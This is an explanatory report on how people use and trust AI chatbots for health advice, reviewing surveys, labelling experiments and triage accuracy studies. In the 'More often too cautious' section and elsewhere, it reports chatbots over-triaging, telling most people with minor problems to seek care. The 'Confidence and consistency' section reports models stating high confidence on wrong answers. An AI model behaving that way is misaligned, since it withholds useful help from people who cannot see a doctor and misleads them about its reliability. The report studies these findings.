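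Not following up with a doctor is weak evidence that AI replaced one, since many questions never needed a doctor. West Health and Gallup measured replacement more directly by asking people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether its advice had led them to skip a provider they would otherwise have seen. Of these, 14% said yes and 84% still saw a provider. West Health estimates that the 14% represents roughly 14 million Americans, but this doesn't fit its estimate that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

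Some of those skipped visits will have been unnecessary, and skipping them saved everyone time. Others may have been like the one the man with double vision put off. A survey can't separate the two, because respondents often don't know which kind they skipped.

Some people turn to AI for health advice because they cannot afford a doctor or get an appointment. Among recent users earning under $24,000 a year, 32% told Gallup that they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Many of these people could not realistically have got professional advice instead, so it would be misleading to say that they all chose AI over a doctor.

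Less is known about whether people check the advice or act on it. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those, 12 (19%) cross-checked what they were told and 30 (48%) followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. This is odd, because one would expect people who check advice less to trust it more. Perhaps many of them were just curious and had little reason to check an answer they weren't going to use.

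But 63 people is a very small group. Even if they had been a random sample of chatbot users, the true rate of cross-checking could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%, and the true rate of following advice from 36% to 60%. They also answered before most of the recent growth in chatbot use.

One experiment looked directly at whether AI replaces other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group met more people in person, spent more time socialising and became slightly less lonely. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence of replacement than any of the polls.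 However, it mostly concerns everyday help. 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, so AI had probably been replacing colleagues and friends more often than doctors.

### Whether AI changes trust in doctors

People who consult AI may skip the doctor's visit, or they may go but believe the doctor less. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) looked for the second effect in China by interviewing 48 people who had used AI to interpret symptoms and then surveying 546 others.

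The interviewees mostly used AI for symptoms that were worrying but not obviously serious, or that came on at a bad time. One had a painful flare-up of gum disease late at night, and the AI suggested that irrigation, or flushing out the affected area, might help. The next day the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of this and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. Many participants hid the fact that such questions came from AI. One worried that the doctor would think "I didn't trust him and then treat me differently". Those who did mention AI generally got fuller explanations from their doctors.

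Most of those interviewed said their trust in doctors had held steady or grown. Some trusted a diagnosis more because the AI system had reached the same one, and others because it explained reasoning the doctor had been too rushed to explain. Such agreement can mislead, as it did for the man with double vision. The main exception was a participant with radiating pain. AI suggested shingles, but the first doctor wanted a breast examination because there was no rash. The examination found nothing wrong, a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the participant trusted the first doctor less afterwards. That may have been unfair, since checking for something serious can be good medicine even when the result is negative.

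In the survey, people who thought more highly of AI's explanations also tended to trust doctors more. Respondents rated doctors at 3.82 out of 5 as a source of health information, chatbots at 3.66, family or friends at 3.63 and search engines at 3.26. The correlation doesn't show that AI builds trust in doctors, because some people are more trusting than others and would rate both highly. More importantly, Ding and Wang accepted only respondents who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so anyone who had stopped going to doctors because of AI was probably excluded.

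Doctors may also lose trust by using AI. In an experiment reported in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. They saw the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic when the description mentioned AI use, even if the AI only handled administration. Average willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 for administrative AI and to 3.16 for diagnostic AI. These drops are modest, and the fictional doctor had no reputation, so patients who have seen the same doctor for many years might not care.

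### What makes an answer believable

People who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how it reads. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how well this works. NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers took 150 medical questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, an online platform where doctors volunteer answers to strangers' questions. They had an LLM answer the same questions, and four physicians graded whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). Based on their grades, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy. The researchers then chose 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and showed them to 300 members of the public in three experiments of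 100 each.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each of ten answers. They were right about half the time, the rate expected by chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, participants rated answers without being told the source. They found the high-accuracy AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors' or slightly better, and were about as willing to follow them as the doctors' answers. Some of the low-accuracy advice was potentially harmful, and some would have led people to seek medical attention they didn't need. In the third experiment, participants were told who had supposedly written the answers, and they trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

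Weaknesses in the study make its headline result less alarming than it sounds. The model is more than two years old, and its answers averaged only about 40 words, so the 44% is no guide to current chatbots. "Low accuracy" meant that most of the grades were "maybe" or worse, which covers vague answers as well as false ones. The doctors also set a low bar. One forum reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, is full of misspellings and unclosed brackets. The expert raters found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', so the public was partly right to prefer them. But a comparison with hurried forum posts doesn't show that AI can match a consultation.

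Still, participants had no reliable way to tell which answers were bad, and newer models may make bad answers harder to spot. If a chatbot makes fewer mistakes but they read as well as its correct answers, readers get less practice at noticing them.

The experiments also suggest that people were responding to how easy the answers were to understand. Participants rated their understanding at 4.53 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.56 for low-accuracy AI answers and 4.32 for doctors' answers, so fluency helped low-accuracy answers as much as high-accuracy ones. Neither length nor a standard measure of reading difficulty differed significantly between the groups of answers, so the AI's advantage probably came from tidier organisation rather than simpler words.

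Completeness may matter even more. Ding and Wang's interviewees complained that web searches gave them fragments and frightened them, whereas AI gave them a structured explanation. "It didn't exaggerate the risks, and I stopped imagining the worst," one said. But a chatbot usually merges its sources into a single account, so readers may never learn of disagreements that a page of search results would have shown them.

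Lack and colleagues argue that showing a chatbot's reasoning also encourages users to believe it, though they have not tested this in an experiment. Many chatbots display steps such as "first I identify the relevant variables", or at least a label such as "analysing". This looks like a person thinking a problem through, so users find it natural to treat the software as something that can make judgements. That alone isn't enough to make them defer to it, just as they wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose merely because people can think. According to Lack and colleagues, users defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines that match or beat human experts have encouraged that belief.

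A chatbot's human-like manner may have a similar effect. In ordinary conversation, we expect people to say only what they believe or have evidence for. Research on witnesses also suggests that listeners rely heavily on how confident a speaker sounds, even when the testimony contradicts itself. People may judge a chatbot's confident sentences in the same way.

Lack and colleagues cite mixed evidence for their argument. In research they cite, merely showing an explanation increased trust in an AI system, even though the explanation was random and unrelated to the output, which supports their argument fairly well. They also note that fewer than 1% of people click through to check the sources behind Google's AI summaries. This is much weaker support, because someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has no reason to click. A better test would give people the same chatbot answers with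 and without the displayed steps and compare how many answers they believed.

### Why people mark down advice labelled as AI

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of overtrust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people scenarios in which a patient receives medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, but some thought it came from a doctor, some from AI and some from a doctor working with AI. Those who thought AI was involved at all found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

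*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a similar preference among 1,502 American adults. Participants read advice supposedly from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and rated it as more credible when it was attributed to the human, though they generally saw the AI advice as competent. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so the findings may not apply to someone who skims a search page without noticing where the advice comes from.

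These results are compatible with Shekar and colleagues' because the experiments measure different things. Blind ratings compare two different texts, while the labelling experiments keep the text the same and change the name attached to it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that readers who don't know the source rate a doctor's forum answer 3.5 out of 5 and a chatbot's answer 4.0, and that labelling any answer as AI lowers its rating by 0.3. If both answers were correctly labelled, readers would still rate the chatbot's higher, at 3.7 to 3.5. People can therefore be biased against AI advice and still prefer it.

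In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at identifying whether psychological advice came from an expert or from AI, yet they rated advice more favourably when they believed an expert had written it. The authors interpret this as a bias in favour of experts, but the clinicians could also have attributed advice to experts because they already liked it.

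The experiments also recruit a broad sample of people and give them an AI answer, whereas in ordinary life people choose to ask a chatbot for advice. In KFF's first poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it. Either way, an average across the whole public will understate how much users believe AI advice.

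The usual preference may also be weaker among people who are sceptical of medicine. Landrum and colleagues found that the more sceptical participants were, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was and the less competent they thought the human nurse was. People who distrust doctors may therefore be more likely than most to believe a chatbot, and less likely to ask a doctor whether it was right.

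People also use AI without trusting it much. When Gallup and West Health allowed a neutral answer, recent users split almost evenly between trusting AI health information, distrusting it and doing neither, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Of these recent users, 67% had been curious to see what AI would say. Monthly use for health nearly doubled in the two years to May 2026, but Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI in general had become less positive that year, especially among young adults.

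A label identifies only the source of advice, so it counts against a correct answer as much as a false one. General distrust of AI therefore protects people less than distrust aimed mainly at wrong answers would. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, whether the advice matched common sense affected participants about as much as its source did, and sometimes more. They doubted accurate advice that ran against their expectations, particularly when the patient had chest discomfort. Someone who is wary of chatbots may therefore still accept a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

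## How accurate AI health advice is when the model is tested alone

People who can't judge health advice by reading it need to know how often it is right. Researchers usually measure this without patients. They write short medical cases, called vignettes, and doctors set a reference answer for each one. The researchers then give the cases to a model and use a scoring rule to decide whether each reply matches the reference answer. A score of 90% means only that the model agreed with these doctors on 90% of these cases under this rule. Different cases, doctors or rules can produce a very different score.

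### Difficult diagnoses

On difficult diagnoses, the best AI systems now score far higher than doctors working alone. In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

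*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had already described how the complex cases work. In Microsoft's test, the model or doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and has not improved on antibiotics. Either can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. Most earlier tests gave the model all the facts at once and a list of diagnoses to choose from, so it never had to decide what to find out.

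Another LLM, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The files don't contain results for every test someone might order, and at first the gatekeeper replied that the missing results were not available. This revealed which tests were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

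A third LLM, the "judge", compares the final diagnosis with the published one and gives it a mark from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. A diagnosis with the right kind of disease but the wrong cause gets a 3, which counts as wrong. The company's doctors also graded 112 of these diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, usually because they thought the judge was too strict.

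MAI-DxO is not a new model. It makes an existing LLM play a panel of five doctors, who keep a list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, veto poor-value tests and check the panel's work. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% by itself and 79.9% inside MAI-DxO, while the estimated cost of the visits and tests fell from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. The panel therefore mainly saved money, and most of the diagnostic ability came from an ordinary commercial model. (A more expensive version of MAI-DxO reached 85.5%.)

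The size of MAI-DxO's lead depends partly on what the doctors were allowed to use. They scored 22% on the complex cases without references, and letting them look things up narrowed the gap from 61 percentage points to 47. Generalists would normally also consult specialists about such puzzling cases, but Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. The emergency department cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still 33 points.

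A simulated case leaves out much of a doctor's work. Someone has already examined the patient and recorded the findings, and the gatekeeper reports them accurately in clinical language. Real patients forget things, leave them out or describe them oddly. All of the journal's cases also end in a diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who is healthy. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

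Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School tested an OpenAI model on real emergency department cases. They compared its diagnoses with those of two experienced doctors at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, and the model did better overall, as reported in The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. The model was o1, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), and much stronger models have been released since. The hospital had already treated the patients, so the model did not have to interview anyone.

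### Deciding how urgent a case is

People at home with a worrying symptom often care more about whether to go to hospital than about which disease they have. Triage means judging how urgently someone needs care, and under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives triage advice, among other things. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

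For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and mentioned a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 resulting messages once.

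Three doctors had used published guidelines to decide how urgent the case in each vignette was. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two adjacent urgency levels. The other half had a single right answer, and on these ChatGPT Health did well with cases of intermediate urgency but badly with the least and most urgent ones.

| Right answer | Vignettes | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|
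| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The study's headline result, in the last row, is that ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%).

Those 64 responses cover only two situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health identified slightly high carbon dioxide in his blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

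Sixteen variants of one asthma case show how ChatGPT Health handles that case, but we can't infer much from them about emergencies in general. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Adding these to the 64 responses behind the headline figure gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or about one in six. That isn't the true rate either, because the cases weren't a random sample of the emergencies that people bring to chatbots. The good result on strokes is only partly reassuring for someone like the man with double vision, because his symptoms came and went.

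Other people's opinions influenced ChatGPT Health's recommendations. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, its recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such an opinion, compared with 3.3% without one. But the doctors still considered almost all the shifted recommendations acceptable. Barriers to care had no significant effect.

Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the study was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. When the diabetic patient supplied his test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in four of eight responses if he was Black and one of eight if he was white, but a split at least that uneven would occur 28% of the time if the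 five errors fell at random among the sixteen responses.

When the right answer was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 95% of responses to symptoms alone, compared with 34% when the message included findings such as a negative strep test. Most people asking from home have no such findings, so their experience would be closer to the 95% figure.

The researchers also checked a safety feature, a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his thoughts, but in none when he added that his blood tests were normal, even though normal results didn't make him any safer. It appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and less reliably for people who had a method in mind than for someone who didn't.

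### The same cases in a different format

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt was more like an exam than a conversation. It required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, state its confidence as a percentage and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much these rules affected the result.

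They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the variant of each with a white man, no barrier to care and no outside opinion. They tried the original prompt and three alternatives. For two of these, an LLM rewrote the vignettes as a patient might put them, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the results. When the models answered in free text, two other LLMs decided which of the four letters each answer matched.

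| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the 4 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The format had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on the emergency cases. With the original prompt, all the errors came from the asthma case without test results. With patient-style wording and free text, the error rate was about the same as ChatGPT Health's headline figure, but every answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. A typical reply to the diabetic patient without test results told him to check his blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high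 or he couldn't take them. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the LLMs that scored this advice often put it in the less urgent category. When the models had to reply to the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

Scoring may not explain all of the errors. Each format produced a fresh answer, so the models may really have given less urgent advice in free text. A patient told to "be seen today" rather than "go now" might also wait until the evening. But 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% included a question for the patient. In ordinary use the patient could reply and the advice could change, for better or worse, but these tests stopped after one answer.

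In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. When the models had to answer with a letter, three of the five recommended emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts. In free text, the same three recommended it all 25 times. The other two, both from Anthropic, recommended it every time in both formats. Researchers therefore can't correct for a multiple-choice format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

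The two teams also disagree about the reference answer for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay care in such a case, but the doctor who checked answers for the replication did not think it had to count as an emergency. Neither side has conclusive evidence. Ramaswamy's three doctors agreed closely with one another, but all three had co-written the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The replication relied on a single doctor. Excluding the asthma case, ChatGPT Health made 5 errors in 32 responses (16%), all of them on one diabetic patient.

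The study doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues doesn't refute the study either. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They point out that in the original data it under-triaged only one of the four emergencies in the variant they used. But that variant makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. The asthma case without test results had 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care only in that one.

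Using a single variant also hides the effect of other people's opinions, which can be large. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the diabetic case without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without another person's opinion but in only one of the eight that included one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. The replication has no bearing on the crisis banner, which is part of the product and doesn't depend on how anyone scores the advice.

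The results suggest that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health consistently rated one kind of asthma attack as less urgent than three doctors did, and that some other systems did better on the same cases. It is unknown how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The researchers told Mount Sinai that their findings were not a reason to abandon such tools altogether.

### More often too cautious

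ChatGPT Health's tendency to recommend too much care for minor problems has received less attention than its missed emergencies, but other studies have found this kind of error more consistently. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes in March 2026. The cases ranged from depression to psychosis and from routine problems to emergencies. For each case, the model received one long message with all the relevant facts, written as if by the patient or someone close to them, and chose one of four levels of urgency.

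In 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), the models recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care. They made 763 errors in the opposite direction, recommending more urgent care than needed. They were right on 46% of routine cases and 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, and the latter is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Unlike those for ChatGPT Health, each reference answer here was the level of urgency that an LLM had written the vignette to fit. A psychiatrist then checked each vignette. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, and two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. With that much disagreement, no model could score close to 100%, and some of the models' "errors" are probably reasonable opinions. But the models did similarly on emergencies that at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed on, under-triaging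 8.1%.

In the emergencies they missed, the models often recognised that the patient was getting much worse but gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar danger sign, such as suicidal intent. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with the man who could still speak in full sentences. The answer format mattered less than in the asthma case. When the researchers removed the four options and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the models still recommended immediate care in 96% of emergencies.

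The models that missed the fewest emergencies also over-triaged the most. They were similarly good at ranking cases by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the line between one level and the next. A developer can therefore reduce missed emergencies by making a model more cautious, but more people will then seek care they don't need. (Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot.)

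Over-caution can make a model less accurate than a rule that ignores the patient's symptoms. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel gave ten ChatGPT models 45 symptom descriptions that people had posted on a website where doctors answer questions. Two doctors had judged that 2 of the people needed emergency care, 30 needed an ordinary appointment and 13 could look after themselves. With a plain prompt, the models were right 63.3% of the time. A program that always advised an ordinary appointment would have been right in 30 of the 45 cases, or 66.7%.

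Most of the errors were in the 13 cases where people could look after themselves, which the models got right only 13.4% of the time. Without those cases, the models would have scored about 84%. Accuracy on the self-care cases rose to 29.8% when the researchers told the models to reason the way experienced people do when they recognise a familiar situation.

Overly cautious advice usually does less harm than advice that isn't cautious enough, but a chatbot that tells nearly everyone to see a doctor is not much use to people who consulted it because they couldn't see one.

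### More recent models

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, through their public websites in July 2026. The models answered 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in their own words, and two lung specialists scored the replies without knowing which model had written them. The other triage tests had made models choose a lettered answer or used LLMs as judges.

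| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage of the 50 emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Clinically consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

A third of the questions were emergencies, a much larger share than in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted a hard test. ChatGPT-5.5 rated four of the 50 emergencies as less urgent than they were. With so few cases, its true rate of this error in emergencies could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The other models made more errors, so the choice of chatbot can matter, though developers have since released newer models.

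These errors are also hard for users to notice because emergencies are rare. If one health question in a hundred concerns an emergency and a chatbot under-triages 8% of emergencies, it would make this mistake 8 times in 10,000 questions. Almost all users would have only good experiences with it, but they could learn very little from those experiences about how it would handle an emergency.

### Confidence and consistency

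A chatbot's signs of doubt help users only if those signs match how often it is wrong. Researchers call this match calibration. About 90% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct.

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric test, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they judged an emergency to be less urgent than it was. Only about 53% of all answers matched the reference level, so at most about 56% of the high-confidence answers can have matched it. Most of the mismatches were too cautious by one level, so the advice was safer than this figure suggests. But a user who sought a second opinion only when the model's confidence was not high would not have sought one for any of those 23 emergencies.

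Users might instead ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes. Chatbots can give different answers to identical questions because they select each fragment of text partly at random. Xiao and colleagues asked all their questions twice, about ten days apart. The advice was not clinically consistent on 9 of the 150 questions for ChatGPT-5.5, 16 for Gemini and 23 for Grok (calculated from the percentages in the last row of their results). Chance may not explain all of these differences, because the companies may have changed their models in the meantime, but a patient would be affected either way.

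Weilnhammer and colleagues found more stable results. When they sent each message to the models three times, the urgency ratings hardly changed. However, they had lowered the setting that controls randomness to 0.2, while Kopka and Feufel used the default of 1 to imitate ordinary ChatGPT. People using a chatbot at home may therefore see more variation than the psychiatric test suggests.

Asking a model the same question again won't expose an error if the model repeats it. ChatGPT Health gave the same advice, which understated the urgency, in 15 of the 16 variants of the asthma case that left out test results. If each answer independently had that same chance of being wrong, someone who asked twice would get the wrong advice both times in about 88% of cases.

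## What patients and clinicians decide after taking AI advice

A model tested alone receives all the facts of a case, but a patient at home has to decide which facts to mention and then how to interpret the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports how much accuracy is lost at each step.

Between August and October 2024, researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if they were happening to the participant. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants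 to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

### How the right answer gets lost

The models were very good at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario. They did worse in conversation with participants, and the participants' own answers were worse still.

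| | Relevant condition | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models talking to participants | about 69% | not measured |
| Participants who used a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Participants who did not | 47% | about 43% |

(The figures in the last row come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.)

Some of the loss came from what participants typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made it hard for the model to suggest anything else.

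The models also made mistakes. Two replies dealt mainly with a phrase that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model told a user to call part of an American phone number and then, in the same conversation, to call the Australian emergency number. In the most worrying example, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain that usually causes a sudden, severe headache. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. The first participant could not have known that slightly different wording would have produced the right advice.

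The larger loss came after the conversation, when participants decided which conditions to report. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions participants reported, 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This fits Shekar and colleagues' finding that people can't tell good AI answers from bad ones by reading them. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few were more careful. Some steered the model away from a mistake, and one withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

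### No better than a web search

People who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't, which is the study's worst result for chatbots. However, choosing the right care matters more than naming the condition, since someone with bleeding around the brain who goes to hospital can be diagnosed there. The scoring also favoured people who listed several conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any one of them was on the doctors' list.

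All four groups did about equally badly at choosing care. With 600 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points in either direction. On their institute's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that we are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results on naming conditions support this, but the results on choosing care suggest that a chatbot in 2024 was about as useful as a web search.

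The models weren't very good at choosing care either, which was part of the problem. GPT-4o did best, choosing correctly 64.7% of the time when it had the full scenario. Someone who typed in everything and copied its answer would have done clearly better than 43%, but would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Recent models tested alone more often err by recommending too much care than too little, so an over-cautious chatbot might correct people's tendency to wait too long. Bean and colleagues found that users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

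Developers can't easily replace real people with simulated patients when testing AI advice. Bean and colleagues also had an LLM play the patient, with instructions to consult another model and then answer the same two questions. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results. They were also unnaturally consistent, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing care, and didn't predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. Models' scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

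The participants were also not ill, but were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms. A frightened person with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic and leave out more. All three models are now more than two years old, and Bean and colleagues regard their results as a minimum for what newer models could achieve. Models that ask more questions should recover some of the information that users leave out, but it is less clear that they would help users choose between several plausible suggestions.

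### What is known about newer models

A much larger trial in China could help to answer this. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* had 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, list up to three possible causes and choose how soon to seek care. They then looked the case up with either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, and answered again. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how often people using each tool corrected a wrong answer, and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The university finished the trial in July 2025 but does not appear to have published any results by December 2026.

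The trial, whose results are not out yet, excludes people who finished implausibly quickly, but the limit is three minutes for the search engine group and six minutes for the DeepSeek group. Someone who took four minutes would therefore count only if they had used a search engine. If people who rush do worse, this rule will make DeepSeek look better than it was. The versions of DeepSeek in the trial, v3 and r1, are also no longer new.

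Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, studied 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free website that asks people about their own symptoms and recommends a level of care. Visitors chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot. The same medical software chose the advice in both, and the LLM only handled the chatbot's conversation. The study therefore shows how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot, but not how accurate LLM advice is.

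Afterwards, the site asked users whether they intended to follow the recommendation. Of the chatbot users who answered, 34.3% did. The share depended enormously on what the chatbot had recommended:

| Chatbot's recommendation | Users who answered | Intended to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 625 | 85.4% |
| Emergency department | 723 | 23.7% |
| Ambulance | 339 | 11.5% |

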